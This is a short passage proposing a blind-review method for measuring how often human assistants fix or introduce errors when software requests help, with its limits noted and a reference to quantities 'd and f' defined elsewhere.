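Companies could learn much more from ordinary requests for help. Each time the software asks for help, it could also record the answer it would have chosen. Reviewers could watch what happened next and mark both answers right or wrong, without knowing which came from the person. Companies could then count how many of the software's errors the assistants corrected and how many of its correct answers they replaced with wrong ones.

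This would still miss cases in which the software was wrong but had high confidence and sent no request, and recorded footage can't always show what would have happened after a different answer. But this would measure d and f on real requests, which none of the crash statistics do.
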